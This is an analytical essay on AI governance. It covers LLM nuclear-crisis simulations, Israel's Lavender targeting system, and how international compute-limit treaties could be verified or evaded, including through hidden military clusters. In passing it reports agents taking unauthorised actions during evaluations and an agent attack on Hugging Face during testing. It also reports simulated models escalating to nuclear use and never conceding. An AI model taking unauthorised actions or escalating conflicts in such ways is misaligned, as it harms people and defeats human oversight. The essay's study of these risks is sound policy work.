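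In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and privately chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced an action with a more aggressive one to imitate an accident, and only the side whose action was changed was told.

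Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when simulated accidents worsened choices that were already extreme. In 329 turns, no model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one, so a safety test without a deadline might have made it look restrained.

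*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) found much more restraint. The researchers gave eight models multiple-choice questions based on 151 scenarios written by international relations experts. Half of the scenarios were about crises that might escalate. The researchers varied the country the model was advising and asked each question five times with the options in random order, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of its answers, but the models threatened to use them in 8 to 22 per cent.

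Both studies tested GPT-5.2. Part of the difference arises because Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, and a 2 per cent chance of nuclear use on each turn would add up to about 28 per cent (1 − 0.98^16). The rest probably comes from the design, because Payne's models were trying to beat an opponent that was also escalating, while Jensen and colleagues asked for a single recommendation. Neither study had human players for comparison, so the percentages don't show whether a model is more dangerous than a general. Jensen and colleagues, however, cite an earlier US–China war game in which models could be more aggressive than national security experts.

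The models' inconsistency may worry an army more than their average answer, because an officer who asks a question once won't know whether the model would answer it the same way again. In the crisis scenarios, a model gave the same answer all five times to only 43 per cent of the questions. For 24 per cent, it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

Developers could test for these tendencies before release and try to train them away, and any improvement would carry over to the versions armies use. European rules don't specifically require this. The EU's code of practice lists four dangers that developers must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Bad advice to a government in a crisis is not on the list. A military-only restriction can keep the final decision with a person, and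 seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised to do that for nuclear weapons. But that promise doesn't cover the AI analysis a leader may read before deciding.

### Targeting in Gaza

Some of the most worrying military AI has little to do with frontier models. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, a system that scored almost everyone in Gaza on how likely they were to be a militant. The officers said that Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people early in the war. The army had checked a sample and found Lavender right about 90 per cent of the time, which would mean roughly 3,700 mistakes. Officers often spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants and described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence.

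Rules for general-purpose models would probably not cover Lavender, even if they had no military exemption. The European Commission generally counts a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language, images or video. Lavender produces a score instead. The army has not published its training compute, but a scoring program can be tiny. One with 10 million adjustable numbers, trained on 100 passes through the records of Gaza's 2.3 million people, would need about 1.4 × 10^16 FLOP, assuming six operations per number for each record on each pass. That is about one seven-millionth of the Commission's threshold.

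A use restriction could cover Lavender, but one that merely required a person to approve each target would have permitted the 20-second checks.

General-purpose models had a supporting role in Gaza. AP reported in 2025 that the Israeli army used commercial AI from Microsoft and OpenAI, and transcribed and translated intercepted messages before comparing them with its own targeting systems. One officer described a machine translation that confused an Arabic word for part of a grenade launcher with the word for "payment", which could have put innocent people on a target list. General rules that made commercial translation more reliable might prevent some of these mistakes, but they wouldn't affect how Lavender scored people or how many civilian deaths a commander would accept.

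### Which dangers does each strategy reach?

| Danger | Military-only restriction | General shaping |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty targeting | Can require careful human checks or ban some systems | Can make commercial models more reliable, but misses specialised software |
| Mass surveillance | Can bind the army, but not the police or civilian agencies | Does little, because surveillance uses ordinary reading and sorting skills |
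| Escalation in a crisis | Can keep the final decision with a person | Can reduce aggressive or inconsistent advice, if developers test for it |
| Cyber or biological attack | Misses criminals and terrorists | Can limit what the public gets, but armies may keep hacking tools |
| Loss of control over advanced AI | Misses accidents at companies | Can require tests and safeguards during development |

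Shaping AI development as a whole has the least effect on mass surveillance. A developer can't remove a model's ability to summarise private messages without also removing its ability to summarise customer complaints. It could train the model to refuse to monitor citizens, but the agency that wants to monitor them is also a customer, and it is asking for fewer refusals.

More armies want AI help with cyber attacks than with biological attacks, although the two look similar in the table. Many armies want to hack their enemies, so they will ask for models without the limits that apply to the public. Few governments want a model that helps with biological weapons, so if developers removed that ability from their ordinary models, most armies would have no reason to restore it.

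The risk of losing control of AI is the best argument for shaping its development as a whole. A company was testing the agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026, so no rule for armies would have applied to them. Schwab and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute recorded nineteen cases of agents taking unauthorised action during ten evaluation runs. Armies also want to keep control of their software, and would probably keep any safeguard that worked without getting in their way. Military rules would still matter, because a model that escapes control can do more damage if an army has connected it to weapons.

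Neither strategy addresses every concern. Someone who mainly fears another system like Lavender has good reason to work on restrictions for armies, while someone who mainly fears losing control of advanced AI would do better to work on general rules.

### Rules for all government AI

A government could close part of the gap by passing a separate law on its own use of AI, including military use. *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, from the research organisation Forethought, proposes this for the United States. Forethought argues that companies are badly placed to police governments, partly because contracts often forbid them from keeping any data. The proposed rules would also cover intelligence agencies and police, which a military-only restriction would miss.

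Forethought worries most about a leader using AI against the leader's own country. In 2024 several South Korean commanders refused orders during a constitutional crisis, and Forethought thinks this probably prevented something worse. An army of AI agents that obeyed every instruction would not provide that check. Forethought therefore wants Congress to consider requiring "law-following AI", which developers would train to obey the law as well as the user. It admits that nobody has settled which laws the AI should follow or how it should determine whether an order breaks them. A model that misclassified a lawful order as illegal could also put soldiers in danger.

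Such a law would also answer the Pentagon's objection to Anthropic's limits, because the limits would come from Congress. Every supplier would have to train its models to follow them, so the Pentagon couldn't avoid them by switching to a competitor.

For autonomous weapons, Forethought suggests limiting how much force one person can command, requiring several people to authorise an attack, and restricting where the weapons work. A Pentagon directive now governs these weapons, but the Pentagon could withdraw it at any time. Other proposals would require agencies to log their use of AI and keep the logs as federal records, and would use software to alert a court or congressional committee to suspicious behaviour. Whistleblowers in national security agencies could speak more freely to Congress, and the Government Accountability Office would get more resources to audit secret uses of AI.

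Forethought sees the defence and intelligence bills that Congress passes every year as a realistic way to make these changes, because adding a provision to a bill that has to pass is easier than passing a new bill. Forethought accepts that some rules could slow the adoption of AI, and prefers those that reduce capability only slightly. By that standard, logging is a better place to start than law-following AI, which could refuse an order during a battle.

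## Could rival states check each other's compliance with limits on AI development?

A national law like that binds only one country's government and its suppliers. If it also slowed the country's AI development, its leaders would want to know that rivals were slowing down too. States may therefore refuse limits on AI development as a whole, just as they may refuse limits on military AI, unless they can check each other's compliance.

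A limit on all training runs above a certain size makes inspection easier in one respect, because inspectors don't have to work out whether a model is for civilian or military use. But inspections still expose secrets, the other half of Vaynman and Volpe's problem, and inspectors would need access to every large cluster of chips, including those that serve armed forces. If the treaty exempted military clusters, as the EU's AI Act exempts military AI systems, each country could move its forbidden runs to a military base.

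### Counting the chips

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a low-tech way to start checking compliance. Each government would declare which data centres hold AI chips, how many there are and who owns them. Foreign inspectors would visit, check a random sample of chips against their serial numbers, and leave cameras so that nobody could remove chips unnoticed. New chips are easier to follow, because fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced ones and inspectors could track each chip from the factory to its data centre.

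Older chips are harder to find. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace all but roughly a million of the rest. But a training run of 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in California's law, needs only about 32,000 chips for 90 days.

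### Checking what the chips do

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to tell training from permitted work, such as answering customers' questions. One method is to account for the chips' time. Suppose a data centre has 50,000 chips, or 108 million chip-hours over 90 days. At the speed assumed earlier for California's threshold, a training run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 69 million chip-hours. If the operator can prove that 60 million chip-hours went to permitted work, the remaining 48 million are too few for the run. But two data centres with 48 million unexplained chip-hours each could have done it together, so inspectors have to add up the unexplained hours across the whole country.

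To prove what the chips did, the operator keeps a log and lets inspectors check parts of it. The inspectors rerun the same code on the same data in a separate data centre and compare the results. Both countries have to trust this second data centre not to leak, because the code and weights may be among a government's most closely guarded secrets.

A cruder method needs no access to code. Engineers connect the chips in groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group and slow links to the outside. The slow links can carry written questions and answers, but not the much larger amounts of data that chips must exchange to train a model together. Inspectors need only check the cables and network equipment and monitor them with cameras. Scher and Thiergart consider this one of the most promising options if governments need something soon. However, it could hinder permitted work with images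 and video, and new training methods might need less communication. Inspectors could also measure how much power the chips use, but a state might disguise training as ordinary use by running it 20 per cent slower.

Hardware might eventually do some of the checking. One design seals an AI chip in a box with a small secure processor, and the box destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. The processor records what the chip does or stops it from exchanging data with unapproved chips. Each country would need to be confident that the other had not built a secret weakness into the box.

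*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), describes six layers of checks. Three are technical: security features inside AI chips, devices that tap the network between them, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on people: whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. The layers are largely independent, so an employee could still expose a state that had fooled the sensors.

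| Method | What it can show | Estimated time until ready |
|---|---|---|
| Register of chips and owners | Where each country says its chips are | Under 1 year |
| Counting chips on site | Whether the register is right | Under 1 year |
| Joint monitoring of entrances | Whether chips come or go in secret | Under 2 years |
| Chips that report their location | Roughly where each chip is | 2–4 years |
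| Tamper-evident chips | Whether someone has interfered with a chip | 1–5 years |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Whatever insiders know and will tell | Little preparation needed |

The last row follows Baker and colleagues, who say it is unclear how well these methods work. The other rows are Scher and Thiergart's estimates from November 2024, which assume strong political support. A year later, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) published a draft treaty with commentary, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They knew of no significant progress on secure chips, one of the harder methods, and still expected the chips to take two to five years. Baker and colleagues think states could probably get around all three technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. A treaty signed soon would therefore depend mostly on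 counting chips and on people willing to talk.

### Inspectors near military secrets

A treaty could require countries to keep AI data centres away from sensitive military sites, so that inspectors could count chips without also seeing nearby missiles. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues includes a narrower provision, under which governments would try not to house AI chips with unrelated computers. As a precedent, it cites START I, a 1991 US–Soviet treaty that made long-range missiles easier to monitor by banning them from space-launch sites. Another advantage of a rule about military sites is that any large AI cluster found on a base would be a violation, whatever its chips were being used for.

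Such a rule would protect what is near a data centre but not the information on its chips. An army would still need computers to run its classified models, and that work would be just as secret wherever the computers were.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) explains how American and Russian inspectors counted warheads under New START, a treaty that expired in February 2026, without learning how the warheads worked. The host opened the front of the missile but put a soft cover over the warheads. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) describes these limited, tightly scripted visits as a possible model for data centres. They would work well for counting chips. But while every warhead counts towards the limit, a chip breaks the rules only if it does forbidden work, which inspectors could not detect if the work were hidden from them.

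The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitors civilian nuclear sites with more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. Many proposals for AI inspections use it as a model, but it did not start with such powers. Belfield points out that the agency took thirteen years to agree on its model inspection agreement. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, add that its invasive inspections apply largely to regional powers, and that great powers have not accepted anything similar. That claim is a little too strong for inspections in general, because START I led to hundreds of them in its first few years. However, those inspectors counted weapons, and neither side asked to supervise the other's research.

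### A hidden military cluster

Suppose two rivals, A and B, agree to declare every training run above 10^26 FLOP and let each other monitor it. B secretly puts 20,000 chips on an air base and starts a run that will take about 145 days.

A might notice that chips are missing. If B diverted them from new production, tracking chips from the factory should show that they are missing, but not where they went. If B bought them before the treaty, they may be among the roughly one million chips that nobody has traced.

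A might also notice the building, because the cluster needs about 20 megawatts of power and enough cooling to match. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a program that searches satellite pictures for data centres. In a test, it found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. The best clue is a row of large cooling towers beside a building much too small to need them. But B could put the cluster in a mine, or divide it among 20 sites with 1,000 chips each, where the cooling equipment would look like a hotel's. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that putting 100,000 chips under the sea is feasible, but so expensive that only an operator who cared mainly about secrecy would do it, and repair work might give the site away. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

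A's remaining source of information is the people who install and repair the chips and write the training code, any of whom might tell A about the work. The draft treaty offers whistleblowers and their families asylum, partly because intelligence agencies may be unable to see inside military facilities. But people who work on an air base have usually passed security checks and may believe they are protecting their country.

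Suppose a technician contacts state A on day 50 of state B's training run. A asks B for an explanation, B denies everything, and inspectors get in on day 70. The run is just under half complete, so B has no finished model yet. If B can stall until day 150, the model exists and there may be copies anywhere. By then, according to *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), the treaty has provided information but not a warning.

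The inspectors would need to know how many chips state B had, how the chips were connected and what they had been used for to establish that B broke the limit. In the process, they would visit an air base and learn how quickly B can gather computing power, where its bottlenecks are and where it does secret work.

A's suspicion could also be wrong. If the building turned out to hold computers that sort intelligence reports, B could clear itself only by revealing many of the same secrets. Next time B might refuse, and A couldn't tell whether B was hiding a violation. Baker and colleagues suggest that a treaty could presume a violation when a state won't cooperate, as in nuclear non-proliferation. That would discourage stalling, but it would also force armies to choose between exposing lawful secrets and looking guilty.

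### Does better monitoring help?

Daley, a professor at Western University in Canada, argues that better monitoring can make an agreement harder to reach, and begins with a dispute from 1963. The United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers couldn't always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would sometimes have to visit the site. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year, and the Americans wanted seven. No instrument could show which number was right, because that depended on how much doubt each government would tolerate. The two sides also disagreed on other points, and the treaty they signed that year didn't cover underground tests.

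Opponents of a full ban on nuclear tests correctly argued that a state might hide a test by setting off the bomb in a large enough cavern, which would weaken the tremors. They assumed this would be fairly easy, while supporters stressed the difficulty. The science could not settle how much risk was acceptable.

Daley expects an AI treaty to get caught in a loop. A government that fears spying will give inspectors less data, which will increase its rival's doubts about compliance. Opponents of the treaty will use those doubts to demand stricter checks, which will make the first government more afraid of spying. Better analysis can speed up this loop, because the same AI that detects a forbidden training run in records of chips and electricity can also work out how often a laboratory runs experiments and when its next model is due. A cautious government must also consider what a rival could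 learn from those records later with better AI.

Daley's main remedy is to design checks that reveal as little as possible beyond whether a state complied, and to let the inspected state see what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. Researchers have reduced leaks of other information in six small tasks, but nobody has shown that this works against a hostile state. Daley also wants the two sides to test monitoring methods together before they negotiate. Scientists did this for two decades before the 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests, a pace far too slow for AI.

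Some verification methods probably reveal much more to a rival than others. A rival would learn little from a chip count that it couldn't partly guess from satellite images and sales records, but it could learn a great deal from a tap on the network between the chips. The negotiators of the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty avoided this problem by banning only the nuclear tests they could detect from a distance. An AI treaty could likewise cover only training runs too large to hide, but it would then permit smaller runs, which can produce more capable models each year as algorithms improve.

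Daley discusses a modest agreement in which both countries keep developing AI and only warn each other about large training runs. Even that requires both countries to want to avoid surprises. If the leading country thinks its lead could become permanent, it has little reason to give warnings.

### Two designs for a treaty

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is much more ambitious. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which fears that superintelligence would cause human extinction. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, about a third of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3, and require approval for runs above 10^22 FLOP. Governments would have 120 days to register every cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Sixteen H100s would need about two years to reach the banned level.

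A limit that low covers nearly everything that matters but is very hard to police. It is about 600 times smaller than the clusters satellites can reliably find, so governments would depend on sales records, their own police and informers. The draft also bans research that would make training much more efficient, because otherwise a dangerous training run might eventually fit on a few chips. Verifying that ban would mean interviewing researchers and tracking where they work, and a small group with ordinary computers could be very hard to catch.

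Unlike most AI laws, the draft has no military exemption. Sensitive sites can have more automated checks and fewer visits from foreign inspectors, but they still have to show that they aren't training forbidden models. The commentary accepts that armies and intelligence agencies may not want any monitoring and that other countries may resent the special treatment. Lighter checks would also make military sites the obvious place to cheat.

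A country that suspects a hidden site can ask for a challenge inspection. The host must grant access within 24 hours of the treaty's executive council calling for one, up to 20 times a year. But the council decides by consensus, and its first two members are the United States and China, so each could veto an inspection of its own bases. A veto would look suspicious, but both countries would have little to go on besides their own intelligence services. The procedure would work better on an air base in a third country than on one in the United States or China.

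In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) assumes that China and the members of NATO have agreed to a similar limit on computing power, and asks how that limit should end. The arms control and environmental treaties that Finke examined mainly explain how a member can leave early, and none specifies what would have to happen for the whole treaty to end. The draft treaty is meant to last until advanced AI is no longer catastrophically dangerous, which could take decades. It lists possible signs of that, such as a long record of success in making AI systems safe. Finke would start with a fixed period and set up a new organisation to decide, by the end of that period, what conditions would make further development safe.

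Finke would also let a member leave with four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances, such as a country outside the treaty starting to build a data centre that would let it catch up. The fastest that anyone has built a frontier data centre so far is about four months, so a member that reacted at once could leave in time to stay ahead.

An easy exit might help persuade a nervous defence ministry to join, but it also makes the treaty less reassuring, because a rival could be training large models again within months. Still, a rival that left openly would give four months' warning, which a hidden cluster might not. Finke assumes that members can't switch off each other's chips, so a member that cheated would mainly risk its reputation. And because the limit lasts for a fixed period, companies that expect it to lapse can spend the last year preparing to race.

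### Would great powers give up something this useful?

Even good inspections can't help if the most powerful states don't want to be limited. Emery-Xu and colleagues reviewed arms control treaties since the mid-nineteenth century and found no clear case of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no substitute.

States have agreed to limit some weapons when they had a better alternative or saw little use for them. They could give up biological weapons because nuclear weapons were a better deterrent. The Outer Space Treaty banned nuclear weapons in orbit when few people thought they would be useful there. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited missile defences that would have wasted money without changing the strategic balance, and the United States withdrew once such defences began to look practical. Advanced AI might not have a substitute,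 since a country that gave it up could hardly get the same help with planning, intelligence and weapons research from anything else.

They also cite the Acheson–Lilienthal Report of 1946, which advised the US government on atomic energy. The report unanimously rejected relying on inspections alone, partly because it predicted endless arguments about which uses were acceptable. It proposed that an international body control the dangerous materials itself, starting with the uranium mines, but that plan also failed.

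This history is a serious warning, but it is hard to know how much it proves. There have been few powerful military technologies, and once states have given one up, it is easy to say they never really needed it. The naval treaty of 1922 is hard to classify. It made the major navies scrap dozens of their largest warships, which were among the most powerful weapons of the time, but it capped the fleets and let every navy keep some battleships.

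The draft treaty would limit training but let armies keep using the models they already had, so they would give up less than under a complete ban. That is a large gap for anyone worried about how armies use AI now. Scher and colleagues say that checking whether someone is training a new model is much easier than checking what people do with an old one, so even a well-verified treaty could leave today's targeting and surveillance much as they are.

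The argument from history also assumes that more capable AI would be a useful weapon. If superintelligence would endanger whoever built it, as *The Manhattan Trap* argues, each government would have its own reason to hold back and could accept weaker checks on the others. It would still want to know whether its rivals also believed in the danger, which inspectors cannot measure.

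## Who would have to act, and do they want to?

Any attempt to shape AI development as a whole needs the United States most, because American companies train most frontier models and design most of the chips. It needs China next, because Chinese companies publish the best open-weight models. Other governments have to work through their markets, their part of the chip supply chain or diplomacy.

### The White House

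President Trump's remarks on AI rules vary with the occasion. On September 14, 2026, he called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). In early November, Reuters quoted him as saying "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China. On November 19, he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported.

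His administration has controlled AI companies more tightly than that suggests. In June it asked developers to submit advanced models for review up to 30 days before giving them to trusted partners (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). It also asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners at first, and its export controls made Anthropic withdraw two models from the public until the end of the month. By October, Conner (2026) was calling the result a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*. The administration had not published the framework behind it, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered. In early December the White House's AI task force gave frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors.

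The executive is therefore already using some of the tools for shaping AI development as a whole, but no statute requires it to continue. The president can delay a company's next model and also commands the military that wants to buy it, so a company that needs White House approval may hesitate to refuse the Pentagon.

### Congress

Three bills before Congress in December would put federal oversight of AI into law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). None would override stronger state laws.

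Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of three proposals and sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, is the only one with a Republican backer. It would place government evaluators inside companies and let officials limit how fast a model's capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

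Hashim and colleagues do not mention defence in their comparison, but the July version of the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Trahan has since revised, shows how such a law might treat it. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes "lawful activity of the Federal Government", so auditors would have to consider whether criminals could use a model to build a cyber weapon, but not whether the Pentagon might lawfully do so. A developer could delay publishing its safety report on a model it supplied in secret for national security, but would still have to send the report to the Commerce Department. This would give a civilian official some information about models made only for the Pentagon, which the EU's rules do not.

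The July text also made the commerce secretary's emergency orders the only way for anyone, including the president, to halt a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would make it harder to improvise measures like those of June, though the Pentagon could still exclude a supplier on other grounds. The regulator could raise the computing threshold of 10^26 FLOP but not lower it to keep up with better algorithms, which looks like a mistake.

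In June Schiff also introduced the Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act, which would limit the Pentagon's use of AI in lethal strikes, according to UPI's *Sen. Schiff introduces bill to restrict Defense Department's use of AI*. He has sponsored both a military-only restriction and a general law within six months, so legislators evidently don't have to choose between the two strategies.

Passing any of these bills will be difficult. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats from January. They would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that end a filibuster, and about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators to override a veto by Trump. AI bills have also moved slowly in the House. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that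 none of the eleven bills one committee cleared in the summer had reached the House floor by mid-September.

Voters have given Congress a reason to act on AI. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56 per cent said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. But voters also passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres, so many of those polled may have been thinking about electricity bills. The poll is therefore weak evidence that voters want limits on frontier models, and it doesn't show what they think about military AI.

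Even a popular bill may not cover the kind of incident it is meant to address. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, two representatives proposed an AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers systems that companies offer to others and incidents outside structured testing. However, the attack began during a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released.

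### AI companies, chip makers and cloud providers

The leading AI companies say they want to slow down. On September 12 Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay calling for slower progress, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI agreed. The same month Altman, Amodei and Musk joined the heads of Google, Meta and Nvidia in signing an accord with Trump. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that the accord relies largely on voluntary measures, such as safety checks by internal and external auditors.

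On November 30 Amodei went further. He proposed letting the government block unsafe models and perhaps having companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. He still called a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

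A company can sincerely want a rule that slows everyone while refusing to slow down alone, because it would lose customers to competitors. Voluntary sacrifices are better evidence of a company's intentions than the rules it asks for. Anthropic says it delayed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. That is nearly half of the three months by which Kimi trails the best closed models, so the delay is a real sacrifice, though a small one compared with the dangers Amodei describes.

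Chip makers have less reason to support limits, because they earn more when everyone trains larger models. Nvidia is now in a weak position to resist them. In late October the New York Times reported that US officials suspected a woman close to its chief executive, Jensen Huang, of working for Chinese intelligence. She had been an executive at a data-centre company accused of helping China get restricted chips. Members of both parties responded by trying to add tighter export controls to the annual defence bill. A proposed Senate amendment would ban exports of some of the most powerful chips to China and other countries, while the version the House passed had nothing comparable (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). These proposals would restrict China's access to chips but would not limit how many an American company may use.

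Cloud providers can see who rents computing power, and the export rule of November 19 requires some of them to act on that information. A data-centre operator may need a licence before it starts using chips it already owns to serve a company headquartered in China. Similar rules could help regulators find large domestic training runs. But Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle also supply the Pentagon's classified networks and are unlikely to volunteer to police that customer.

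### China, smaller states and the UN

China's government says it favours international rules made through the UN, and it objects to American export controls. In a 2023 governance initiative, it asked major powers to be prudent with military AI, and in July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation. Since 2023 China has required security assessments for many chatbots, but only for services offered to the public, which leaves out the army. None of this commits China to limiting the size of training runs or keeping model weights closed. But it suggests that Beijing might discuss general rules if they also bound American companies, though nobody has yet made it a specific proposal for such rules.

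Smaller states have been more willing to sign agreements. On November 9 six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web reported that signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared warnings about serious incidents, without deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The Paris Call could still make testing more normal, but it is seriously weakened by the absence of the two governments whose countries host nearly all frontier developers.

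Schwab and colleagues write that countries without a frontier developer have to govern models built elsewhere, by companies they can neither license nor tax. They cite the policy writer Anton Leicht, who thinks such states can achieve more by regulating how people use models than by trying to constrain their developers. They also cite a Chatham House argument that meaningful coordination will become feasible only after a cross-border AI crisis. Both arguments fit most of these countries better than they fit the EU, which has a large market, or the Netherlands and Japan, which make chip-making machines.

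On November 23 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called on countries to develop a global framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported. He can't make countries meet that deadline. The UN has also separated military from civilian AI in its own work. The General Assembly limited the scientific panel on AI it created in 2025 to non-military matters.

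### Would defence ministries block general rules?

The Pentagon is a small customer for AI. Paul Scharre told Carnegie Council that the US military spends about 1 per cent of its budget on AI, according to the best independent estimates, and he repeated the figure to Rodriguez, a podcast host, in October 2025. The Pentagon's 2026 budget request includes about $13.4 billion for autonomous systems out of roughly $1 trillion, or 1.3 per cent, though that pays for drones as well as software. AI's share has probably risen since, as the Pentagon has put more commercial models on its classified networks.

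The Pentagon's spending also used to give it far more influence over technology. Scharre says the Pentagon paid for 36 per cent of the world's research and development in 1960, but only about 3 per cent by the time of the Carnegie Council interview. It could once make a field like rocketry grow by funding it, but it can't do that with AI, so it relies on its legal powers, including supply chain designations and the Defense Production Act. Under the June executive order, it also helps to develop, through the National Security Agency, the classified tests that determine which frontier models the government reviews.

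A defence ministry has good reasons to support some general rules. No commander wants a model that invents facts or deceives its user. Even the *AI Guardrails Act* summary from Sen. Slotkin's office (2026), which describes a bill to restrain military AI, begins by urging the armed forces to adopt "verified and validated" AI faster. A bill from Sen. Gillibrand's office (2026) lists incidents that the Pentagon should be told about, including models that evade safeguards, deceive people or act without authorisation. In October, senators from both parties proposed new reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for the Pentagon's large AI contractors (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). These proposals come from senators, not the Pentagon, but they would give it information it now has to take on trust from suppliers.

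The Pentagon has mixed interests in protecting model weights. It would benefit if foreign spies found it harder to steal an American model, but it also wants American open-weight models. It may therefore support strict security for closed models and still oppose a ban on publishing weights.

It would probably resist rules that delay new models, cap training or require models to refuse lawful orders. A presidential memorandum in June told military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster, and the Pentagon fought Anthropic for months over two exceptions. Legislators could avoid much of this opposition by regulating developers and leaving military use alone, as the July FRONTIER Act mostly did. They would then get tests and incident reports, but no say over surveillance or targeting.

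### What can researchers and employees do?

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, by Ted Fujimoto and Jacob Benz of the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, argues that researchers should do more than advise diplomats. It says arms control has reduced past dangers but isn't ready for AI, because private companies lead AI development, the technology is digital, and it can change substantially during a single negotiation. Diplomats can't decide which behaviour to limit until somebody defines it precisely and finds a way to measure it, and AI researchers are best placed to do that.

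They concede that it may be too early for binding limits, because governments are still working out what they want from AI, and favour confidence-building measures in the meantime. Under these measures, rivals share information about their research and military systems without agreeing to reduce anything.

This is a good case for giving researchers the lead on verification, where the tools barely exist, but a weaker one for letting them lead arms control as a whole. A better verification test would not have changed the minds of the governments that resisted a treaty in Geneva. Many AI researchers also work for companies that sell to armed forces, which could make a rival government doubt their neutrality.

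Employees have sometimes made a company give up military work, but without ending the work. Project Maven continued after Google withdrew in 2018, and Google now sells to the Pentagon again. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off an Israeli military intelligence unit's access to some cloud and AI services, after months of staff protests and a Guardian report that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. The Guardian also reported that the unit planned to move the data to Amazon.

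Employees may have more success when they ask for rules that apply to every company. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately slow automated AI development. Chief executives and chief scientists signed too, which they could do without losing customers to a competitor. According to Rep. Whitesides's office, the statement led directly to a bill that would have the government's AI testing centre monitor how far AI systems are developing their successors. Monitoring is much less than the employees asked for, but Amodei's proposals in November also used their language of pacing the frontier.

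### The smallest coalitions

How many governments must act depends on who could get around the measure. Five places control important steps in making advanced chips: the United States designs them, Taiwan manufactures most of them, South Korea makes most of the memory, and the Netherlands and Japan supply essential machines. One government can require tests of the models its own companies train, but keeping dangerous model weights from being published requires action by every country with a developer capable of producing them.

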